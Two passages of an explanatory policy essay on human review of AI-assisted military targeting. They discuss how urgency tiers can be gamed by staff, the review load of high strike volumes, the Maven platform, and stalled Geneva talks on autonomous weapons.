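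Tiers help less when people can choose the tier. The Kabul cell believed it faced an imminent attack, though it followed the car for eight hours, and anyone who wants a quick approval has a reason to call a target urgent. Fast-moving targets also get the least checking under this scheme, though staff may have identified them only minutes earlier. The number of targets is another problem. By Airwars' count in Just Security, American and Israeli forces hit 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, or about 425 a day. If many of them moved, even a short check for each would need a large staff around the clock. The Senate's tiers would not solve this, because they sort AI systems by the human judgement each requires. Maven handles both barracks and launchers, so a single category for the whole platform would be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

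Enemies may not accept similar limits. In November 2026, 128 countries agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing themselves to a binding treaty. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks* reports that Russia obstructed the talks and that the United States also opposed swift binding rules. An army that waits for a second source could face an enemy that doesn't. When missile batteries are firing at each other, the delay could decide which survives, and the Human Authority bill allows for this by exempting missile defence. The risk of delay is a much weaker reason to attack a building on the basis of an old record. The duty to verify does not depend on the enemy's conduct, and hitting a school does not weaken the enemy's navy.
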